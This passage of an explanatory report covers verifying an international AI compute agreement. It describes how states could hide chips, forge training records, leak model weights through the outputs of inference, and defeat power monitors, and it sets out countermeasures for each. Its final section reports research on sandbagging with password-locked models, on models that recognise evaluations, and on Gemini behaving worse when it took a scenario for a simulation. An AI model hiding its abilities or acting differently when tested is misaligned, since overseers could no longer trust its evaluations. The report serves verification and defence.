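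A declared data centre might be an even easier place to hide chips, because it already has power, cooling, guards and regular deliveries. A hidden hall drawing 22 megawatts would add less than 5 per cent to the consumption of a 500-megawatt site. B's best chance of finding it would be to compare the building with its plans and inspect rooms that supposedly contain no chips, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests. Satellites could help only if they had photographed the extra hall during construction. Baker and colleagues classify satellite images as a supplement to their six verification layers because they consider the images less robust.

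### One run across many sites

A could also split the cluster among several networked buildings, an approach developers call distributed training. Each site would then be much smaller than the one B is looking for.

| Number of sites | H100s at each | Power at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | 22 MW |
| 4 | 4,000 | 5.6 MW |
| 20 | 800 | 1.1 MW |
| 1,000 | 16 | 22 kW |

Dividing the cluster into just four sites would take each below the 10-megawatt line, but A would struggle to send data between them fast enough. In the simplest method, each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites combine their corrections after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, one set of corrections is about two terabytes. A connection of 25 gigabits per second, faster than almost any home connection, would take nearly 11 minutes to send it, but a 180-day run with a million steps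 allows only about 16 seconds per step.

Developers can reduce the traffic by combining corrections less often, and Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to work well enough for a state that doesn't mind the extra cost. They suggest, for example, that a government could easily afford to pay 30 per cent more to divide 100,000 chips among 20 sites.

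An agreement's rules can make small sites easier to hide. The agreement proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), originally required registration only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips counted as one cluster if they were in the same place, had fast connections between them or worked together over a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) later pointed out that a violator could exploit this rule by collecting thousands of chips in groups below the limit, then denying wrongdoing if inspectors found one of the groups.

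MIRI responded by adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. In its simulations, this nearly doubles the cost of a secret run and forces the violator to use five times as many sites. MIRI now considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret, since it would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians to visit them. However, the simulations extrapolate from published experiments to runs much larger than anyone has attempted this way. MIRI's conclusion also depends on states having already located most existing chips.

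More sites give B more chances to find one. If B had an independent 5 per cent chance of recognising each of 20 sites, it would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. With 1,000 sites and a 0.5 per cent chance for each, the chance of finding at least one would be over 99 per cent. But if each of the 1,000 sites looked like a small office, and the chance of recognising it fell to 0.01 per cent, B would have a less than 10 per cent chance of finding any. Even after finding one, B would still have to show that the 16 chips in the office belonged to a larger network.

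B will therefore often have to work with indirect signs, most of which also have innocent explanations.

| What A might be doing | Sign that B might notice | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Understating a factory's output | The factory buys more memory than its reported chips need | It is building up a reserve |
| Passing chips through a dealer | The dealer orders more servers than it has room or power for | Its new data centre is late |
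| Reporting working chips as broken | A's failure rate is well above that of other owners | A bad batch, or poor cooling |
| Hiding a hall in a declared data centre | The site uses more power than its declared chips need | Inefficient cooling |
| Training across many small sites | Unrelated offices exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals | Routine backups |

The sign involving the dealer comes from a real case, in which American prosecutors allege that a front company ordered far more servers than it could store or use, and that most of them went on to China. B can ask A to explain each sign and then check the explanation. If A says that a data centre is late, for instance, B should at least find a building site there.

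### Better chips make hiding easier

The computation a chip can do per watt has been growing by about 1.6 times a year, according to figures that Scher and Thiergart cite. If that continued, a cluster able to perform 10^26 FLOP in 180 days would need less than 9 megawatts after two years, down from 22. It would then fall below the 10-megawatt line even if A made no effort to hide it.

Better algorithms may also lead A and B to lower their limit. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If A and B lowered the limit at the same rate, it would be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years. A cluster of 1,800 H100s could reach that in 180 days, using 2.5 megawatts, or about 1 megawatt with the more efficient chips. A verifier using satellites would have little chance of distinguishing a site that uses so little power from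 a hospital.

Chip records don't lose their usefulness as quickly when the limit falls. B can follow a chip from the factory whether it ends up in a group of 16,000 or 16, although a lower limit requires more accurate records. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the parties track all new chips from the day their agreement starts, B needs to search only for chips made before then. The longer governments wait to start, the more chips B will have to search for.

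## Checking what declared chips were used for

Once B knows how many chips A has declared, it knows the most work those chips could have done, but not what they did. In the earlier example, A declares 40,000 H100s and reports that 24,000 of them spent 180 days training one model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, while the other 16,000 ran inference. B has to establish that this account is true (finding 1A) and that it leaves nothing out (finding 2A). Repeating some of the declared work is a good test of whether the account is true. To rule out undeclared work, B also has to know how busy the chips were.

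### Repeating part of a training run

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed the basic method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) so that a company could show it had trained a model it claimed to own. During training, the company saves the model's weights at intervals and records which data it used between saves. A sceptic can later load one saved set of weights, repeat the training steps that followed, and check whether they lead to the next saved set.

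Yonadav Shavit applied the idea to rules on large training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his scheme, software on A's chips would occasionally record a hash of the model weights they held. The hash is a short string that works like a cryptographic commitment. Inspectors would read the hashes from a random sample of chips, and A would have to produce a training record that matched each one. The inspectors would then rerun parts of the recorded training on a cluster that both sides trusted.

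Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that Shavit preferred this to zero-knowledge proofs because they are too inefficient for large-scale training. Current proof systems are still resource-intensive and difficult to deploy at scale, according to *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking training that one party does for another.

For A's declared run, the procedure might be:

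1. Before training, A gives B cryptographic commitments to its code and data. The two states then generate a random number together, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. A saves the weights every hour, along with the running averages that the training method uses, and sends B a hash of each saved set. Over 180 days, this divides the run into 4,320 segments.
3. Each week, B picks a few of the latest segments at random.
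4. A takes the weights and data for those segments to a cluster that both sides guard. The cluster checks them against the hashes and repeats the training.
5. The cluster compares its own weights with the ones A saved, and reports only whether the difference is within an agreed tolerance.

Each segment contains about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to occupy 1,000 H100s for a day. If A had falsified a tenth of the segments, checking 29 would have a 95 per cent chance of including a falsified one, and would repeat less than 1 per cent of the run. Storage is also manageable, since the saved weights of a trillion-weight model would fill about 9 petabytes, or roughly 300 large hard drives. Saving the running averages as well would multiply this several times.

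### Forged records

A successful repeat shows that the steps in A's record produce the result A claims, but A might have invented the record afterwards. If inventing it took much less computation than doing the run, A could list a run that never happened and use the 24,000 chips for something else.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud therefore propose a method, proof-of-training-data, that requires more than a successful repeat. The record must be faithful, meaning that the declared steps produce the declared weights, and unique, meaning that nobody could in practice have produced the record without doing the training.

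The original proof-of-learning method does not guarantee uniqueness. In *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Congyu Fang and colleagues presented forgeries that worked across different settings of the test. They concluded that nobody could make the method provably robust without a better understanding of how neural networks learn. Choi and her co-authors proposed several defences, and Baker and colleagues suggest more.

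| What A might do | How B could respond |
|---|---|
| Join the records of two different runs | Check every join for a sudden jump in the weights |
| Start from weights prepared in advance | Use the joint random number to set the starting weights |
| Arrange the data to lead to chosen weights | Use the joint random number to set the order of the data |
| List data that the model never saw | Test whether the model remembers the data it supposedly saw last |
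| Write code that copies in finished weights | Require the code to have the structure of real training |
| List the same job twice | Search for near-duplicates |

Random sampling would rarely expose a single false join among 4,320 segments, so B needs a test cheap enough to run on every segment.

The check on the code relies on the form of gradient descent, the usual training method. At each step i, the program measures the model's error on a batch of data, calculates the gradient g (the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest), and updates the weights W:

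W(i+1) = W(i) + u(g(1), …, g(i))

Here u is a simple function of the gradients so far. B can compute the gradients with its own code and require u to be short. A would then struggle to hide a finished model in the "training data" and copy it into place, because u could change the weights only through gradients.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these defences are rules of thumb with only limited experimental testing, and that someone may find a new attack. The defences also fit some kinds of training badly, such as reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data as it trains. Nobody can fix the order of that data beforehand, so B would also need to check how A generated it.

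### When honest results differ

Even if A is honest, B may not get exactly the same weights. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding loses the 1. Subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. When thousands of chips add up their results, the order may depend on which chip finishes first or on how many chips share the work.

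The agreed tolerance has to allow for these differences. If it is too small, B will accuse an honest A, but if it is too large, A could get away with forgery. Baker and colleagues report that in some of Choi's training experiments, the random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

Inference is easier to make repeatable. A can record the random numbers it used to choose each word, and B can rerun whole batches of requests, since some models process a request differently depending on what else is in the batch. Whole-number arithmetic removes the rounding problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites recent work showing that inference can already be identical to the last bit when the hardware, software and batch size are the same. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released software designed to make results repeatable in one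 of its large models, apparently with little loss of speed.

Exact repetition may require B to use the same type of chip as A, which is a problem if B doesn't trust the manufacturer. B could simulate the chip in software instead, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computation. Simulation would be practical only for very small samples.

### Evidence from the machines

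To find out whether A's chips did anything besides the declared work, B needs evidence from the data centre itself. Chip features, network taps and analog sensors could all provide it.

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-step scale, from ones governments could deploy now to speculative ones. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips and proofs of training, are among the least mature.

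| | Signed records from chips | Network taps | Analog sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What B learns | Which code, data and weights a chip used | Samples or hashes of the data passing through cables | Current, power or heat |
| What B must assume | A cannot forge the chip's signature | The data has no other route | No hidden power supply, and a sound record of normal work |
| Does it fit existing chips? | Only those with secure enough features | Yes between servers, but hardly between chips | Yes |
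| Readiness | Needs research and development, according to Ansari | Parts are on sale, but nobody has shown a complete system | Ready for rough detection, according to Ansari |
| How failure shows | Often not at all | Gaps in the log, but no sign of a second route | False alarms, or not at all |

### Records signed by the chips

Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. For each job, that software could use a secret key stored in the chip to sign a certificate confirming that a particular model came from particular code and data. Baker and colleagues think such certificates could give B the clearest view of what a chip did, and note that a limited open-source version already exists.

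The system software first has to identify the model. A would declare which parts of memory held weights and which held data, but it could disguise a forbidden model's weights as ordinary output. So the software would have to check how the numbers moved during the job. In training, for example, chips repeatedly combine their corrections to the weights.

A might also delete an incriminating certificate. To let B detect this, each chip could keep a count of the certificates it has issued, which can only go up. If the count stood at 500 and A handed over 499 certificates, B would know that one was missing. A could also add unmonitored chips to a monitored cluster, so the monitored chips would have to reject connections from any chip that couldn't prove it was running the approved software.

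But if A extracted a chip's key, it could sign false certificates that looked exactly like real ones. Baker and colleagues doubt that even the next generation of chips will be secure enough to prevent this. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive, since four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A chip could also record how much computation it had done without identifying the job. Ansari notes that H100s already have counters that track their operations. But these were designed for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware, so they are weak evidence against a state that wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure features, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Even if the firms started now, B could not rely on secure counters before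 2032.

### Taps on the cables

A large training run needs constant communication between chips, so B could learn a lot by recording the traffic, but the amount of data makes this difficult in practice. According to Baker and colleagues, a tap between servers would have to handle about 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Traffic between individual chips is at least ten times greater and runs through proprietary connections that engineers would have to redesign. B could store only random samples.

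The samples would include kernels, the small programs that specify a chip's calculations. B could rerun a few to check that A's chips interpret the instructions as B expects. B would then have to work out whether all the kernels together made up the job A had declared, which is an unsolved problem. B could learn little from encrypted traffic unless A supplied the keys on a secure computer.

If a tap could also send data, B might test whether a cluster had room for a hidden job by sending enough random data to fill its memory and then asking for the data back. If the cluster returned everything, it would have had little memory left for another model at that moment.

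### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

The June 2026 paper on fingerprinting proposes a simpler approach, which places a device on the connection between a data centre and the outside world, where there is much less traffic. The device would hash the contents of all incoming and outgoing messages and send only the hashes to B, while A stored the messages. Later, B could choose some of the hashes, and A would take the corresponding messages to a secure facility. Computers there would repeat the declared work and check whether it gave the same output.

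B would compute the hashes on its own processor, which A would not have to trust. A would use a passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, to copy everything the processor sent to B. A could then confirm that the processor sent only hashes.

A might still hide information in the technical labels attached to each message, or in the exact time it was sent. The device would therefore release messages on a fixed schedule and replace any labels that A could choose freely. When it needed a random number, each state would commit to a number before revealing it, and the device would combine the two so that neither state could choose the result.

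The paper estimates the burden for a data centre with 100,000 chips that answers customers' requests at full capacity:

| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Outgoing traffic | 40 gigabytes per second |
| Messages that A must store | 1,260 petabytes per year |
| Hashes that B must store | 200 petabytes per year |
| Cost of drives for A's messages | About €22.5 million, under 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre |

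These figures are deliberately high because they assume that each message contains only one token. This would also be unsafe for A. A model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens, so B could hash each one and look up which token A had sent. The paper recommends putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

Nobody has built the device. The designers report that a Python simulation handled 39 megabits per second, about 8,000 times less than the estimated traffic. The shortfall is due more to the software than to the idea, since other engineers have built hardware that cleans up message labels at 100 gigabits per second. The designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Because the design is untested, there is only weak evidence that the device would withstand a state's best attempts to defeat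 it.

The largest known leak is through the model's answers. When B repeats inference, it has to tolerate small differences, and A could use them to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens per second, A could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, A's 16,000 inference chips would need about 58 days to leak the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model. Exactly repeatable inference would close this leak. Faking hardware failures would let A send only about a kilobit a day.

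Even a perfect version would not stop A from training a forbidden model inside the data centre. It would only make the model hard to get out, and only if A had no other connection, such as a hidden cable or radio. A could keep the model there, then remove the device when ready to leave the agreement. B would therefore still need evidence of how busy the chips were.

### Measuring power and current

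During training, chips calculate together, exchange their results, and start again, typically about once a second. They use more power while calculating than while communicating, so their power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. The pattern is less regular when chips serve customers, because requests arrive at different times.

In two studies from 2026, software learned to recognise training from measurements of this kind. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current in a chip's power cable and distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent with readings from nine types of chip, but the chips reported these readings themselves, so A could falsify them. Both methods did worse against some disguises that the software had not been trained on. Detection fell as low as 43 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's study. It fell as low as 48 per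 cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's, but an additional test raised it to at least 98 per cent. In these worst cases, the disguised work was fine-tuning that adjusts only a small addition to a model. A state is unlikely to use that method for an entire run of 10^26 FLOP.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took the opposite approach. His software looked for any departure from the current recorded during declared work, so it needed no examples of cheating. He tested it on 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, a later version of the H100. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When he ran it continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

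One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. But if each of A's 40,000 chips had a sensor that performed like this, B would receive more than 4,000 false alarms an hour. B could ignore isolated ones, since a large hidden run would have to use thousands of chips at once.

The method depends on accurate recordings of normal work. If the recordings leave out some of the declared work, the software may raise constant alarms, so B at least knows that something is wrong. Training mixed into the recordings can be worse, because B may get no such warning. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds in total) to the 340 windows he used to set the alarm threshold, the software completely missed one form of hidden training and raised no extra alarms. B could not expose the problem by running a known training job as a test, because the software still recognised more than 99 per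 cent of undisguised training. B's inspectors would therefore have to be certain what the chips were doing during the recordings.

Kimpson used a small model on a single chip and did not test his software against an opponent who adjusted the disguise to beat it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked at whole data centres, where one meter at the power supply would be far easier to install than thousands of probes. The method follows the rhythm of training even when it speeds up or slows down, and needs at least two meter readings per second. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

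They also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one worked, which was to vary the work in each training step by an extreme amount. This hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs over a full day. In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the computation needed to produce an equally good model by 93 to 267 per cent. If the same were true of large models, A would need between 31,000 and 59,000 H100s to produce what 16,000 could produce in 180 days without the disguise.

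These results are encouraging for B, and they fill a gap that Ansari noted in April, when no published study had measured how often power monitoring falsely detects training. However, the study's power readings came from a mathematical model, not a real data centre. The method detects a regular rhythm in power use, so other work with a similar rhythm also triggers it. If A's disguise works on the first day, it may keep working for the same reason.

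### Adding up the chips' time

B can also use sensors to measure how much the chips worked in total, then subtract the work A has declared. This is compute accounting. The simplest version counts the hours for which chips were active:

unexplained chip-hours = active chip-hours − declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × share of peak achieved)

A's 24,000 training chips were active for about 104 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent of peak, the declared 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP accounts for all of those hours. But if A had secretly reached 50 per cent, it would have needed only about 19,300 chips for the declared work. The other 4,700 could have performed 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the smaller breach of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP that B wants to detect.

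B could assume 50 per cent efficiency to be safe, but then an honest A that reached only 40 per cent could not account for about a fifth of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that B could estimate the best achievable efficiency for each job, or help A reach it. A might not want that help, because it would have to show B how its software works.

Another option is to estimate the number of operations from the electricity used. This is difficult because the energy per operation depends on the type of arithmetic and the chip's temperature and speed. Chips also often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they may perform more operations than the model requires, and A could exaggerate the difference.

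Small percentage errors matter more when a state has more chips. Suppose A has 500,000 declared chips in ten equal data centres, and B can measure the work at each to within 5 per cent. If all ten measurements are 5 per cent too low, B will overlook the work of 25,000 chips, well over the 16,000 needed for the forbidden run.

The result is better if the errors are independent. With a standard deviation of 5 per cent, the error at each site is typically 2,500 chips. Some errors are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel out:

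√10 × 2,500 ≈ 7,900 chips

An unexplained gap of 16,000 chips would then be about two standard deviations, and if A were honest, a gap that large would appear only about one time in fifty. The smaller breach, which needs only 4,000 chips, is still hard to detect because measurement error alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly a third of the time. To make 4,000 chips equal to two standard deviations, B would have to reduce the error at each site to about 1.3 per cent.

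Adding meters reduces the total error only if the meters' errors are independent. If B put a separate meter on each of the 500,000 chips, and each was independently off by 5 per cent, the total would be off by only about 35 chips. But if all the meters came from the same faulty batch, or B misjudged the efficiency of A's software on every chip, the total could be off by 25,000 chips. B should therefore use several types of meter and more than one way of estimating the work. Baker and colleagues expect external devices to be most useful when a fairly small amount of undeclared computing is not a major concern.

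### Inference and other work

B can check inference by picking past requests at random and repeating them. If the declared model gives the same answers, A has probably described those requests truthfully. B could also require every model in large-scale use to have a declared training history. If A trained a model in a hidden cluster, it would then have difficulty using that model on its declared chips, because the model would have no acceptable history.

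Accounting for all the time that inference takes is harder. Depending on the job and the software, a chip may use from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its peak capacity. When a model generates text, its chips often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. A could use this spare capacity to run a hidden training job alongside the inference. If the hidden job got the equivalent of a quarter of A's 16,000 inference chips, it would reach 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 180 days. Kimpson's software flagged every window with this kind of sharing, but he made only one recording at each level of sharing.

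A might also exaggerate how much inference it did. It could list the same request many times, or include requests whose answers were so predictable that it didn't need to run the model. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for duplicates and asking A to reproduce some of the model's internal calculations as well as its answers. For these checks, A would have to keep customers' requests, so both states would need rules on who could read them.

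AI chips also do work unrelated to AI. For a weather simulation, A could save the state of the simulated atmosphere at intervals, and B could repeat the calculation between two saved states, just as it would for training. If A had screened a million possible drugs, B could repeat the analysis of a random few. For other programs, B might have to inspect the code to check that it was not training a model. If the work was not sensitive, A could show it to B.

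A will probably want to keep some work completely secret. It could move some of this work to ordinary processors, which B doesn't need to monitor because they are too slow for a large training run. If the work stays on AI chips, B has to treat the time they spend on it as unexplained. If A reserved a tenth of its 40,000 chips for a secret military project, B could not account for 4,000 chips, enough to carry out the smaller breach in 180 days.

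## Testing models and data without obtaining them

Suppose B has confirmed that A's 24,000 training chips produced the model A declared. B must still establish finding 1B, that the declared work meets the rules. The agreement only requires A to test the model before deploying it, which means little unless some test result would block deployment. So suppose A and B have also agreed that neither may deploy a model that scores above a set level on questions about making biological weapons.

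B could check this quickly if it had a copy of the model, but A won't hand one over. A could run the test itself if it had B's questions, but it could then train the model to answer those questions badly. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a similar choice in commercial testing, where either the evaluator reveals its questions or the developer gives up its weights. Questions can also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence, for about half of them, that test data had leaked into their training.

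### The neutral data centre

In the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, neither state would have to give way. For A's model, the procedure would be:

1. During training, equipment in A's data centre sends B cryptographic commitments to the code, data and weights.
2. A sends the encrypted model and training records to a neutral data centre. B sends its encrypted tests.
3. Computers there decrypt the files and compare A's with the commitments. If A has substituted a weaker model, the two won't match.
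4. The computers run the tests and tell both states only the agreed result, such as pass or fail.
5. They delete everything secret, in a way that both states can verify.

A third country or an international institution could host the building, with both states controlling what enters and leaves. Each state might also keep the power to wipe or destroy the computers' memory without the other's consent, in case somebody tried to seize the computers. Harack and colleagues suggest building several of these centres in different countries. The states could then repeat a disputed test elsewhere, and no host could win concessions by threatening to close the only centre.

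Disconnecting the building from all networks would help protect the secrets inside. But A and B also need to monitor the building, and their sensors inside can't send them readings if no data may leave. Harack and colleagues leave this problem open.

The tests themselves need little computing power. If B asks 10,000 questions and the model produces 1,000 tokens for each, a model with a trillion weights performs about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Storing the weights takes at least 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At a tenth of their peak speed, those chips would finish in a little over two hours.

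In the same building, B can search A's training data for banned genetic sequences without revealing its list. The commitments prevent A from removing the sequences after training. An exact search would miss a sequence that A had rewritten in another notation, so B could also test the model for knowledge it could have learned only from the banned data.

Encryption can help ensure that models are tested before they are deployed. In one variant, hardware in A's data centre encrypts every finished model with two keys, one from each state, before the model can leave. A can't read the copy that leaves until B supplies its key. This gives A a strong reason to resolve any discrepancy quickly, but it also gives B leverage over A. If the agreement collapsed while B still held its key, A might lose a model that had taken 24,000 chips 180 days to train. The encryption also doesn't stop A from using the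 model inside the original data centre.

### How a chip proves what it is running

Two suspicious states need assurance that the computers in the neutral data centre are running the agreed program and nothing else. Confidential computing can provide this through an enclave, a protected area that even the computer's owner can't look into. Nvidia has included the necessary features in its AI chips since the H100.

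Trask and colleagues describe how this works. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each processor, which uses them to make a private signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine processor. When the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, then signs the list of hashes. B includes a random number in its request, and the signed reply must repeat it, which shows that the reply wasn't recorded earlier.

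B then compares the hashes with the ones it expects. This is useful only if B knows which software produces those hashes. Ideally, both states can build the program from public source code and get exactly the same file. Each can then calculate the right hash for itself and send its secrets only if the enclave reports the same one. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave shuts down.

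This would be enough if A and B could both read the whole program. But the code that runs A's model may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting A hide parts of the code, provided that those parts call only functions on an approved list. The list would include functions that add or multiply tables of numbers, but none that could send data out of the enclave. B would then know that the hidden code couldn't copy B's questions, even without knowing what the code did.

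A could also use confidential computing in its own data centre to produce the commitments in step 1. Both states must then trust that the chips' manufacturer has built in no hidden access and that nobody has stolen a signing key. The alternative is to put special devices on the network, in which case both states must trust that no data takes another route.

Both versions still need the neutral data centre, and the computers there would use confidential computing too. Guards and sensors matter because Nvidia doesn't intend the H100's protection to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, as Harack and colleagues point out. In A's own data centre, A has unsupervised physical access to the chips unless B can monitor them.

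Using a commercial cloud removes the need for the neutral building, but its users must then trust the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not to conspire against them. That assumption may be reasonable when the users are two companies, but it is much weaker when they are two states, because both suppliers might be based in state A, whose government could order them to cooperate.

### How much a short answer can reveal

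A can put an upper limit on what B learns through the agreed result:

bits revealed ≤ log₂(number of possible results)

If B receives a pass-or-fail verdict on each of 10,000 questions, it learns at most 10,000 bits. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so B would need more than four million years to copy it at one such session a day.

The limit doesn't account for how valuable each bit is. Suppose A trained its model on military documents, and B wants to find a radar station somewhere in a region 1,000 kilometres square. If B could disguise the right yes-or-no questions as a safety test, 20 results would be enough to identify which of the region's million one-kilometre squares contains the station, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Ten thousand bits could hold 39 encryption keys of 256 bits, or about 200 words of English, which might be enough to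 explain a new training method.

A therefore has good reason to release less. If B receives only the total number of passes out of 10,000, it learns at most 13.3 bits, and the total mixes the answer to any spying question with thousands of others. But B also loses information that would help it understand a surprising result.

Releasing the model's written answers would reveal much more. Ten thousand answers of 500 tokens each could contain up to about 90 million bits, assuming a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. That is far too little to hold the weights, but B could still use the answers to train its own model to imitate A's. In a treaty test, the software that marks the answers should therefore also run inside the neutral data centre.

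The calculation covers only the official result. If B can also measure exactly when each result arrives, A's model could leak more information through delays. Harack and colleagues cite a finding that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can carry data out of a chip even when the chip uses confidential computing. The states would have to release results on a fixed schedule and keep detailed power readings inside the building.

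### Two pilots

OpenMined, which develops the PySyft software for this kind of work, has taken part in two sets of trials. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the earlier set, which involved Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) in 2024. The participants wanted to know whether two organisations could agree on a test and run it without exchanging their files directly.

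GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for a private Anthropic model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's confidential tests. Each organisation also published a fake version of its file in the same format, so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing the real file. Both organisations reviewed and approved the program, which then ran on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. Only the researcher who started the test received the results.

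Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The pilot showed that the steps worked together and that people slowed them down more than computing did, but not that the system could protect a valuable secret from a serious attack. The program also revealed the model's full design, which a developer would normally want to hide. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* later acknowledged that the pilot had missed the "central milestone" of protecting real confidential assets.

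The trials that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 used real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent auditing organisation, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, with held-back questions that no model had ever processed. The questions covered subjects such as cyberattacks and biological and nuclear weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

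This is much better evidence that such tests are practical, but Trask and colleagues admit several gaps. Removing Google's proprietary functions from the model's software would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the exact operating system. And Google's own services signed and checked the report on what the enclave was running.

So Google owned the model, the cloud and part of the system used to verify the cloud. AVERI knew about the unexamined code and accepted the arrangement. This may well be good enough for an auditor that mainly wants to keep its questions out of future training data. B would be unwise to accept a similar arrangement from A, because A would control nearly everything B relied on to catch it cheating.

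The trials were also small. AVERI's test ran on a single H100, while A's trillion-weight model would need at least 25 chips with encrypted connections between them. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips in a larger cluster might reveal how a model works, and called for research on the problem.

### What a correct test leaves open

If the neutral data centre works perfectly and A's model passes, B knows that one set of weights scored below the agreed level on one set of questions. This result is not enough to show that A's deployed system is safe.

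The questions may not measure the danger, a problem that Baker and colleagues leave to separate research. A model might do badly on written questions about viruses but still help someone to correct a failed experiment. The number of questions also limits what B can conclude. If B asks 300 dangerous questions and the model refuses them all, B can be 95 per cent confident that the model would answer fewer than about 1 per cent of similar questions. If users asked a million, it might still answer several thousand. This estimate also doesn't cover users who ask in ways that B didn't think of.

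The model may also have abilities that it doesn't show. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user supplied a password. A could do the same to pass B's test, then give the password to its own scientists. Keeping the test questions secret offers little protection, because the model can perform badly on the whole subject without having seen the questions.

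A model might also underperform without anyone at A intending it, if it can tell it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues studied this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one example from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the human comparison group reached 92 per cent. A model has to recognise a test before it can behave differently in one, though it may recognise a test and still behave normally.

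Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe. PulseAugur's *Google DeepMind*, a short news summary, describes research in which Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it took a scenario for a game or a simulation without consequences. If that happened in B's test, B might reject a model that would have behaved well with real users. B could reduce both kinds of error by mixing its questions with genuine requests from A's customers, which A could supply inside the neutral data centre. The model receives only its input, so it can't identify which building it is running in unless the input or A's software reveals it.

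Detecting deliberate underperformance is still difficult. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had one team train models to underperform and another try to identify them, which the second team couldn't do reliably. Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the models' full performance. However, such training sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

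That ambiguity matters less for enforcing a limit on dangerous abilities than for accusing A of deceit. If a little training takes A's model over the limit, anyone who obtains the weights could do that training, whatever A intended. B should therefore ask for the right to train a copy of the model inside the neutral data centre before testing it again. A would have to let B's training program alter the copy, but B would still receive only the test result. B could also search A's training records for signs that A had trained the model to perform badly.

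Because of these problems, low scores are weaker evidence than high scores, yet the treaty rule requires B to rely on low scores. A high score proves that the model has the ability, provided that the questions were sound and A hadn't trained the model on them. But a model that has the ability can still score low if the test fails to bring it out.

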